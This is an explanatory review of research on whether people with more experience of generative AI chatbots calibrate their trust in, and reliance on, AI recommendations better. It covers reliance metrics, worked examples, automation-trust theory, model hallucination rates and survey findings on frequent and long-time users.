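# How experience with generative AI affects trust in its recommendations and reliance on them

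## What trust, reliance and experience mean, and how they are measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. Its best-known form is the chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. These chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, so some people now have about four years of practice with them while others are just starting. Besides seeking information, many users ask chatbots which laptop to buy, whether a mole looks dangerous, or what to watch tonight. An AI recommendation is an answer, choice or course of action that an AI proposes and a person may accept or reject. A recommender is a system whose purpose is to make such proposals, such as a chatbot or the software that suggests films on a streaming service.

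Do people with long or heavy experience of generative AI accept more of its right recommendations, and reject more of its wrong ones, than newcomers do? This is hard to answer, partly because researchers use "trust", "reliance" and "experience" to mean several different things, and a finding about one is easily mistaken for a finding about another.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude that the AI will perform well. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take their definition from older research on automation, where trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI". Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the recommendation. An observer can count how often the person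 accepts the recommendation, switches from one answer to another, or delegates the whole task.

People who trust an AI more tend to rely on it more, but the relationship is loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' trust questionnaire scores correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The link was weaker in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with an AI's help. Trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues draw a comparison with a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available,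 or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

Trust and reliance diverged sharply in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), a small study based on interviews of 60 to 75 minutes with eight computer science graduate students. The students compared pairs of explanations on electrical engineering questions, one from a human source and one from an AI, some correct and some deliberately wrong. They saw the pairs without labels at first, and later with true or swapped labels. When they talked about their habits, they said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but used it anyway. One student knew that it makes mistakes and used it "way more than I probably should", because nobody was there to judge. Another thought it was terrible at maths but still turned to it when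 stuck at two in the morning.

A few clear cases are enough to establish that a person can distrust an AI and still rely on it, but eight students from one discipline cannot show how common this is. The researchers recorded what the students said they did and had no log of what they actually did. The interviews also mostly concern turning to a chatbot for help rather than accepting what it proposes. Someone might open a chatbot twenty times a day and still be very selective about which answers to accept.

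Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the AI's actual performance on the task. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) treat it as the distance between the two. They showed 418 people in the UK fifteen AI predictions each about skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with the AI's performance. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, so people barely separated trusting a prediction from thinking it accurate. The distance also depends on how performance is measured. An AI that catches nearly every melanoma may also raise many false alarms, so a person's trust can be close to one performance score and far from another.

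Average trust can also match an AI's accuracy even when a person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who gives every answer a trust rating of 80 has the same average as someone who rates the right answers 90 and the wrong ones 40, but only the second person's ratings show which answers to reject. A person's trust may also change with the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), one survey participant reported trusting ChatGPT completely when an error would not matter, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

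Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe as a common definition in a literature that has not settled on one. Over-reliance may stem from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. Under-reliance may stem from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A single accepted error is poor evidence of automation bias, since anyone who sensibly follows an AI that is right 80% of the time will accept some wrong recommendations.

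### What counts as experience

Experience is a person's history of using generative AI. It has at least two dimensions: duration, which is how long they have used it, and intensity, which is how often and how extensively they use it. Someone who signed up in early 2023 and asks one question a month has used it for longer, but less intensively, than an office worker who started this spring and now drafts every document with a chatbot. If a survey measures only duration, the occasional user will appear more experienced.

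Several other characteristics often accompany experience but are distinct from it. Familiarity is how well a person says they know AI tools, and it may come from news stories as much as from use. AI knowledge is what a person knows about how AI works and where it fails. AI literacy combines that knowledge with the skill to use AI and evaluate its output. Subject knowledge is what a person knows about the subject in question, such as medicine or mathematics.

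People can use generative AI a lot while knowing very little about it, as one respondent to a survey by Ryser and colleagues did. The survey ran over the winter of 2024–25 with 192 participants, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and included an example of a hallucination, an output that sounds plausible but is false. Most participants (82%) already knew that AI could hallucinate. This respondent, who apparently did not, had been using ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and still trusted it. On seeing the example, they began to doubt it and wondered about giving it up altogether.

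Participants in the study by Ventura and colleagues scored well on a short AI knowledge test, with a median of four out of five, but had little familiarity with AI for detecting skin cancer, averaging about 1.5 on a five-point scale. Answers to the test's five questions were only weakly related to one another, so a high score may not mean much. Among the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who averaged over fifteen years in the field, those with more medical experience moved less towards the AI's advice. Their liking for working with technology predicted neither trust nor reliance. Combining the two measures into one "experience" score would have hidden this difference. Most studies measure all of these qualities by self-report, which has problems of its own.

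### The measures and what they miss

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen of them reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. In their plainest form the two rates are:

Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations received

Under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations received

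Neither rate means much alone. For example, a person who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero. Studies also use different denominators (some divide by the number of cases where person and AI disagreed), so two rates with the same name may not be comparable. A more fundamental problem, which Schemmer and colleagues point out, is that a person who accepts the AI's answer might have given it anyway. The case then counts as reliance even though the AI changed nothing.

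The usual remedy is to ask twice. The person answers, sees the AI's recommendation, and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used a procedure of this kind. For numerical answers it allows a measure of how far the person moved:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone values a used car at 6,000 euros, the AI suggests 8,000, and the person settles on 7,000. The weight of advice is 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5. Ignoring the AI would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1. The result is the same whether the car is worth 8,000 or 5,000, so it measures the AI's influence but not whether that influence improved the estimate. When the first answer is already close to the advice, a small change of mind produces a huge ratio, so Küper and colleagues cut the values off at −1 and 1.

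For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI could have helped, and relative self-reliance (RSR) the cases where it could have done harm:

RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person changed to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

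RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Ideally both scores would be 1, though nobody expects that in practice. The dermatologists fell far short on RAIR. Each of them judged 24 images, and the AI was wrong on five. In 1,384 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, a RAIR of 10%. In 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 487, an RSR of 86%.

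The same data show why the first answer matters. The AI gave 1,115 wrong recommendations in all, and the doctors finished with a wrong answer on 625 of them. A measure that looks only at the endings would report an over-reliance rate of 56%, which sounds like an AI leading doctors badly astray. But in 543 of those 625 cases the doctor had been wrong before seeing any advice. The AI can have talked a doctor out of a right answer in only 82. (Küper and colleagues scored an undecided slider position as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers were really shrugs.)

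RAIR and RSR have limitations too. They exclude every case where the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, which was nearly two thirds of cases among the dermatologists. They also require a first answer, but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) notes that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI gives its advice. Writing down a first answer may also make people stick to it. Comparisons between newcomers and experienced users are harder to interpret because people with more subject knowledge start out wrong less often, and probably on harder items, so their RAIR is based on fewer and different cases. A difference in RAIR between two groups could therefore reflect the items as much as the people.

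None of these counts measures how unreasonable a mistake was. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that wrongly following an AI counts as one error whether the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right or had very different chances. They prefer to score reliance on a continuous scale, based on how much the decision stood to gain or lose.

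### A hundred recommendations

In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. A newcomer accepts 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, while an experienced user accepts 64 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Each user works out the rejected items alone and gets half of them correct.

| | Newcomer | Experienced user | Someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
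| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Items rejected | 14 | 32 | 0 |
| Rejected items answered correctly alone | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Final score | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The experienced user is clearly better at telling good recommendations from bad. The over-reliance rate falls from 70% to 20%, while the under-reliance rate rises from 10% to 20%. But the overall result improves by only one point, to the same level as someone who accepted every recommendation, so more scepticism does not necessarily mean better results.

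Rejecting recommendations raises a person's score only if they do better than the AI on the items they reject. The experienced user rejected 32 recommendations, of which 16 were right, and also got 16 right by answering half of those items correctly alone. The newcomer rejected 14, of which 8 were right, but got only 7 right alone and so lost a point. If both could solve three quarters of their rejected items, the experienced user would score 88 and the newcomer 82.5, because the experienced user is better at spotting the AI's errors. If they could solve only a quarter, the experienced user, who rejects more, would score 72 and the newcomer 75.5. The result depends mostly on subject knowledge, which time spent with chatbots doesn't guarantee.

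In yes-or-no decisions, the score is simpler to calculate because rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. The score is the number of right recommendations accepted plus the number of wrong ones rejected, which gives 78 for the newcomer and 80 for the experienced user. Schoeffer and colleagues, who analyse this case, show that a person who follows too few recommendations cannot beat the AI, however well they choose which to follow. The threshold is twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%, or 60% for this AI. The experienced user accepts 68%, which is above the threshold, and could have scored between 48 and 88 with that many acceptances.

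The meanings of over-reliance and under-reliance can also vary. Schoeffer and colleagues define them by totals, so people over-rely when they accept a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right, and under-rely when they accept a smaller share. By that definition, the newcomer, who accepts 86%, over-relies, and the experienced user, who accepts 68%, under-relies. Judged item by item, both users over-rely in some cases and under-rely in others.

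Some researchers use a single combined score, the share of recommendations that a person handled appropriately. In the example, that score is 78 for the newcomer and 80 for both the experienced user and the person who accepts everything, so it would not reflect the difference in judgement. A similar problem appears in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the combined score rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons when the AI's advice came with explanations. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People followed the AI slightly more when it gave explanations, but there was no sign that they had become better at spotting its errors.

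The dermatologists are a real example of people doing worse than if they had accepted all the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65% after they saw the advice, while the AI's own accuracy was 79%. Küper and colleagues set the AI's errors in advance, so we can't conclude much from this about how doctors should treat medical AI in general, but it does show how much accuracy people can lose by rejecting advice that is mostly good.

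### What makes a recommendation right

All the formulas so far require knowing which recommendations were right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, note that most research of this kind assumes that a correct answer exists and is known, and that an AI's output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Both assumptions often fail for generative AI. A chatbot's plan for a weekend in Lisbon may contain nine good suggestions and a museum that has closed. A traveller who keeps seven of the ten, asks for changes twice and ends up with a plan that is partly their own has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the chatbot's recommendations.

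Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the person's final version, for instance by counting the edits between the two. This measures partial acceptance well enough, but it doesn't show whether the person was right to keep the parts they kept.

Another option is to judge the decision by what the person could have known when making it. Fok and Weld call this approach strategy-graded and the ordinary one outcome-graded. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in a hundred thousand where it is wrong, an outcome-graded measure counts this as over-reliance. A strategy-graded measure counts it as a sensible choice, which fits most people's intuition.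 The same reasoning partly excuses the newcomer in the example of the hundred recommendations. A person who can expect to be right half the time alone should normally follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, unless something about a particular answer seems wrong. But strategy grading needs a fair estimate of how well the AI and the person each perform on that type of question, and such estimates rarely exist for the varied things people ask chatbots.

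*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. The same problem arises with matters of taste. No expert can mark a film recommendation right or wrong, and the only test is whether the viewer is later glad to have watched the film. Ibrahim and colleagues offer definitions based on outcomes, which fit such cases. Over-reliance is relying on the AI and not getting the result one wanted. Under-reliance is missing that result by not relying on the AI, when only relying on it would have brought the result about. They add that the outcomes of advice and planning may take days or weeks to show.

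These definitions can be applied to matters of taste, but they count someone who follows a suggestion and dislikes the film as over-reliant even if everything else on offer that evening would have been worse. It seems fairer to call a recommendation right when the person ends up more satisfied than they would have been with their own choice, but that requires knowing how satisfied their own choice would have made them. Under-reliance is even harder to measure, because nobody has a satisfaction rating for a film they refused to watch. Acceptance, which companies like to count, shows only that the suggestion was attractive beforehand.

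A researcher could randomly assign people to watch the recommender's suggestion on some evenings and their own choice on others. Comparing average satisfaction would show whether following the recommender generally makes people more satisfied, but not which individual refusals were mistakes. Without a design like this, comparisons between newcomers and experienced users have a selection problem. If experienced users accept only suggestions they already expect to like, their satisfaction with accepted films will look higher than newcomers', even if they would have loved every film they turned down.

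## Why practice might improve or distort trust

Experienced chatbot users have seen far more of a chatbot's answers than newcomers have, so their trust might match its performance more closely. Research on autopilots, factory controllers and navigation aids, most of it older than chatbots, gives some reasons to expect this, but also reasons to expect that practice will make trust less accurate.

### How trust and use feed each other

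*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust and reliance as a loop. People who rely on a machine see how it performs, which changes how much they trust it and then how much they rely on it. People who distrust a machine don't use it, so they learn little that could change their minds. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on the machine for nearly everything and another to do everything by hand.

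Lee and See report that when a machine was unreliable at first, people trusted it less even after it had improved. If the same is true of chatbots, heavy users are partly a self-selected group of people whose first attempts went well. A student whose first ChatGPT essay contained invented references, for example, may have given up and never tried a later model. Heavy users would then trust AI more than light users do, even if practice had not changed anyone's trust.

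A model by Hoff and Bashir (2015) helps separate these possibilities. As Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) explain in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, it draws on more than a decade of experiments and divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's difficulty and risk. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. Practice mainly affects learned trust, but answers to the question "how much do you trust AI?" reflect all three. Heavy users may score higher because they were trusting people to begin with, or because they mostly use AI for work where mistakes do little harm.

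People who are inclined to trust automation can still be careful users of it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected, and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

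### Learning from errors the user sees

Practice might improve trust because users see the AI succeed and fail, and adjust their trust to match. Lee and See report that trust falls after a temporary fault and then recovers. In the driving-simulator study *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), trust in an automated car rose over the first uses, dipped after a malfunction and then recovered. When a fault is permanent, trust falls until people understand the fault and find a way round it.

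People can also learn where a machine fails. In simulated factories, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See call this functional specificity, meaning that people trust particular functions rather than the whole system. A user with this kind of trust might accept a chatbot's summaries but look up every page number it gives. That would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, which a general rise or fall in trust cannot do.

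Predictable faults are easier to learn. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. This is a concern for chatbots because their faults can be hard to predict. A chatbot may answer a question correctly and later get a slightly reworded version wrong.

Seeing errors can also push trust too low. People tend to base their trust in a machine on its worst behaviour, and those who expect perfection may stop using it once they see it make mistakes. This is one way algorithm aversion develops. Experience can correct it only if they keep using the machine long enough to see how often it is right.

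### Errors the user misses

All of this assumes that users find out when the AI is wrong. A programmer usually does, because faulty code often fails to run, but someone who asks about medieval taxation may never find out.

Unnoticed errors can lead users to overestimate an AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a new user starts with a belief equivalent to having seen two successes and two failures. The user adds each new success or failure to these counts and estimates the AI's accuracy as the share of successes. In 20 uses, the AI is right 16 times and wrong four times. A user who notices every error now has 18 successes out of 24, an estimate of 75%. A user who notices only one of the four errors counts the other three as successes, so their estimate is 21 out of 24, or 87.5%.

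| Number of uses | Notices every error | Notices half | Notices a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| Long run | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The long-run figures follow from a formula:

Long-run estimate = 1 − (AI's error rate × share of errors noticed)

Between 20 and 200 uses, the observant user's estimate of the AI's accuracy goes from 5 percentage points too low to less than 1 point too low. The estimate of the user who misses most errors goes from 7.5 points too high to 14 points too high, and this user also becomes much more certain of it. Under the standard statistical model for counts of this kind, after 20 uses this user still sees about a 13% chance that the AI's accuracy is 80% or lower. After 200 uses, they see less than a one-in-a-million chance. More practice of the same kind would not help, because this user doesn't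 see the errors that would correct the estimate.

Users can also mistake right answers for wrong ones. If the user who notices a quarter of the errors also dismisses a fifth of the right answers, their long-run estimate of the AI's accuracy is 79%, which is nearly right even though they misjudge many individual answers.

How many errors people notice probably depends heavily on how well they know the subject. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The researchers linked this to the drivers' greater confidence in their own knowledge of the roads. If the same is true of chatbots, people who know least about a subject will miss the most errors and gain the most unjustified trust from practice. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues,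 2026) reviews a study that fits this idea, in which trust in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) rose more after use among less skilled workers. The review suggests that trust may grow fastest where it least matches how reliable the AI is, but notes that nobody has tested this.

### Habit in place of checking

Users who are able to spot errors may also stop looking for them. Lee and See note that people may monitor a machine less often once they trust it highly, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

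Professional experience may do little to help people notice an automated system's failures. In laboratory studies, people who monitored a highly reliable system while doing other tasks were bad at detecting its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same results with highly experienced pilots and rarer faults. Many people use chatbots under similar conditions, with a deadline and several other things to do.

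Checking less is often sensible, though. Suppose it takes five minutes to check an answer and the AI is wrong once in fifty answers. A user who checks everything spends more than four hours for each error found, which may be worth it for a tax return but not for dinner recipes. The habit of checking less does harm when the user applies it to the tax return as well as the recipes, or keeps it after the AI's error rate has changed. Researchers who run experiments on AI advisers call a related pattern learned dependency.

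Lapsed attention may be fairly easy to restore. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants were substantially better at detecting failures after they took back manual control of an automated monitoring task for ten minutes. Lost skill is a more serious problem. Riva and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun to use it routinely. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline, and the AI was not generative. But if AI use does erode subject knowledge, people who stop checking its recommendations will gradually become less able to check them.

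### The beginner's bubble

Confidence may jump early and settle later, rather than change steadily with practice as the accounts so far predict. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies, four of which followed people as they learned a task with uncertain clues, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Participants did not start out overconfident, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy, which the researchers call a "beginner's bubble".

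Sanchez and Dunning attribute the bubble to people forming theories about the task too eagerly from too few cases. Later cases challenged those theories, and confidence then levelled off while accuracy slowly improved. Confidence later began to rise again. The other two studies looked at financial literacy across age groups. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off, and rose again in late adulthood, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily. Because these studies compared people of different ages, they are weaker evidence of how any one person changes.

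The bubble resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which poor performers overestimate themselves more than good performers do. That effect compares people of different ability, while the bubble concerns change as people learn. The popular graph in which confidence peaks early and then collapses is not the original Dunning–Kruger result. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes that graph as fictional.

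Someone in their third week with a chatbot might form a theory of the same kind, such as "it's fine on history and only gets numbers wrong". The original studies measured people's confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in an AI, though Horowitz and Kahn later tested a version of the bubble with AI advice. Overconfidence could increase or decrease reliance. Users who overestimate their ability to spot bad answers may accept any answer that sounds right, while those who are too sure of their own answers may reject good advice. Lee and See report a similar pattern to the latter, in which people with high self-confidence and low trust in a machine prefer manual control. The bubble theory therefore predicts that moderate users will be the most overconfident, but not whether they will accept too much or too little.

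It is also unclear whether chatbot users' early overconfidence would fade. Participants in the learning studies saw cases that showed where their theories were wrong, but a chatbot user who rarely learns which answers were right could keep a bad theory for years.

### Experience of a model that has gone

Even accurate trust goes out of date, because companies replace their models within months and the models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

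Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, the same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

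These figures leave out every question the model answered correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and never give partial answers. A model with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and declines to answer the other 38 or so questions. A model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers. About 3% of the answers a user receives are wrong in the first case, and about 28% in the second. Someone who has learned from the first model to believe any direct answer would be badly misled by the second.

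Changes in the guessing rate can be just as large within one company's range. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these rates are not strictly comparable with later ones. Newer models don't always guess less. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis credited part of Gemini 4 Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Carbon overtook Argon on the firm's overall index but had a higher guessing rate.

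In the counting example, long experience can make a user slow to notice that an AI has changed. Suppose the observant user, with 200 uses and an estimate of 79%, gets a new model that is right only 60% of the time on this user's questions. If the user treats it as the same AI, 20 more uses lower the estimate only to 78%, while a newcomer with no earlier record would be at 58%. The experienced user would need nearly 600 uses of the new model to get within five points of the true rate. If the new model were instead right 95% of the time, the experienced user would reach 81% after 20 uses and the newcomer 87.5%, so the same delay would produce under-reliance.

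People probably don't weigh all their past experience equally. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most right after it happens, and that the effect then fades. An equation that included this fading accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on automation. Fading memory helps people adjust to a new model, but it also makes their trust swing more after a few lucky or unlucky answers. It helps less if they don't know the model has changed.

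### What each account predicts

| | Newcomers | Moderate users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from observed errors | Trust may be far too high or too low | Trust moves towards actual performance | Trust is most accurate, with the least over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Missed errors | Trust is uncertain and easy to change | Trust is too high | Trust is higher still and hard to change; over-reliance is greatest |
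| Habit | Check often | Check less | Check least, and accept errors they could have spotted |
| Beginner's bubble | Modest confidence | Confidence is furthest above ability | Ability has improved, though confidence may be rising again |
| Out-of-date experience | Adjust quickly to a new model | Adjust more slowly | Adjust most slowly, whether the new model is better or worse |

Missed errors and habit both predict more over-reliance among heavy users, but a researcher could tell them apart by asking those users to check each answer carefully. The problem was habit if they then find the errors, and a lack of knowledge or means if they still can't. A test of the beginner's bubble needs at least three levels of experience, because comparing newcomers with everyone else cannot show a rise followed by a levelling-off. The effect of out-of-date experience should be largest just after a model changes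 and shrink as people use the new one.

More than one account may be true of the same person. A programmer may learn a great deal from a chatbot's mistakes at work and very little from its advice on back pain at home. A study that averaged across both uses could find that experience made almost no difference.

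## What surveys say about long-time and frequent users

Compared with laboratory experiments, surveys can reach far more people and cover years of use. In most surveys, people who use generative AI more often also trust it more. There is less evidence on people who have used it for longer, and almost none on whether either group's trust matches how reliable the AI is.

### Frequent users trust AI more

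*Engagement Intensity as a Learner-Modeling Signal for Adaptive AI Ethics Instruction* (Oh, Talton and Bui, 2026) surveyed 93 bioscience graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, before a required course on research ethics in spring 2025. Participants reported how often they used large language models (LLMs) and rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5. For four of the statements, the table shows the median rating among the 91 people who rated them and the correlation between rating and frequency of use.

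| Statement | Never (10 people) | Rarely (13) | Occasionally (21) | Frequently (27) | Daily (20) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs give accurate general scientific information | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | .37 |
| I trust LLMs on complex ethical or scientific matters | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | .41 |
| I can tell their correct information from their incorrect information | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | .28 |
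| Over-reliance might impair my critical thinking | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | −.35 |

Daily users trusted the models most, but even they leaned towards distrust on complex matters. Their median ratings for general science and for complex matters differed by 1.5 points, compared with half a point among people who never used the models. This would fit Lee and See's idea that practice teaches people to trust particular functions rather than a whole system, but the survey had only ten non-users, too few to prove it.

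Higher trust could also be more accurate. If the models answered most general science questions correctly, as seems likely, then the daily users' median of 4 was more accurate than the non-users' 2. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Frequent users were less worried about over-reliance and more confident that they could spot errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Oh and colleagues note that the lower worry could reflect either justified confidence or reduced sensitivity to the models' failures.

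After a correction for multiple tests, frequency of use was related to all five survey statements, self-rated familiarity to three, and previous education to none. The education question covered courses in AI, computational biology or bioinformatics, so a participant could have answered yes without learning how chatbots make mistakes. The lack of a relationship with education is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI knowledge.

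### Long-time users are not the heaviest users

*Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 450 students at universities in mainland China who had used ChatGPT for one to twenty months, and recorded both duration and intensity of use. Students who had used it for longer reported slightly lighter current use, with a correlation of −.13. Duration accounted for less than 2% of the variation in intensity, so measuring one tells us almost nothing about the other.

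Trust was higher among heavier users here too. It had a correlation of .50 with continued use, a score that combined current use with the intention to keep using ChatGPT. Some of this correlation may come from overlap between the questions. One trust item was about willingness to rely on ChatGPT's responses for academic tasks, and one use item was about intending to use it regularly for study, so a student who agrees with the second will probably agree with the first.

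These students were also unusual. ChatGPT isn't officially available in mainland China, so they had used it through virtual private networks or relay services. Hu points out that such students are probably more technically resourceful than others and may have liked the tool before trying it.

Students who rated their own AI literacy higher also trusted ChatGPT more, again with a correlation of .50. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, which seems to be the opposite pattern. The two results may be compatible, because Hu surveyed only existing users, and being receptive to AI in general differs from trusting a tool one already uses. Hu's literacy scale also relied on self-ratings, such as whether students felt able to assess the trustworthiness of ChatGPT's information. A student who overestimates this ability would score high on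 literacy and might well trust ChatGPT more as a result.

The link between literacy and trust was weaker among students who were more anxious about AI. Among those with low anxiety (one standard deviation below average), each standard deviation of extra literacy was associated with 0.76 standard deviations of extra trust, compared with only 0.25 among those with high anxiety. Hu can't tell which of two explanations is right. Anxiety may stop students from acting on what they know, or anxious students may understand ChatGPT's limits well and distrust it for that reason. If the second explanation is right, a training course that raised anxious students' trust would make that trust less accurate.

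### Heavy users report less reflection

If heavy use turns into habit, we would expect heavy users to examine AI output less closely. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader change in how students think. In spring 2025 they surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it in coursework, and three habits of mind: reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why something works) and critical thinking.

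Students whose trust was one standard deviation above average were an estimated 0.64 standard deviations above average in use. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need for understanding.

The figure for reflection is very large for a survey of this kind, which is reason for caution. Researchers often check whether two questionnaires measure different things by calculating a ratio that should stay below .90. It was .81 for use and reflection and .84 for trust and reflection, so students' answers about AI were barely distinguishable from their answers about reflecting. The result for need for understanding also contains a mistake, because the estimate is −0.21 but the published confidence interval runs from +0.09 to +0.34. The interval is probably missing its minus signs, since need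 for understanding fell from the lightest users to the heaviest.

Choudhuri and colleagues also report that prior experience with generative AI did not protect students. They split the students at the median of self-reported experience and found no significant difference between the halves in any of the relationships above. Heavy use went with less reflection in both groups. This suggests that students do not grow out of the problem, but the evidence is limited. With about 150 students in each half, the analysis could have missed a modest difference, and a median split groups students just above the median with the most experienced. The less experienced half were not necessarily newcomers.

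Knowledge workers may show a similar pattern. In a 2025 survey of 319 of them by Lee and colleagues, which Choudhuri and colleagues cite, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Neither survey measured over-reliance. A student who reflects less on coursework might accept more wrong answers from a chatbot, but might also be saving that effort for answers that look doubtful.

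### What experienced users want AI to recommend

Few surveys ask about everyday recommendations, such as what to buy. *Why AI’s Most Experienced Users Ask Agents Different Questions* (2026) reports one that does, a consumer survey by PYMNTS, a commercial news and research firm that covers payments and retail. Among experienced users, 20% called AI essential for discovering products, compared with 28% of newer users. But 31% of experienced users called it essential for managing finances and banking, compared with 13% of newer users.

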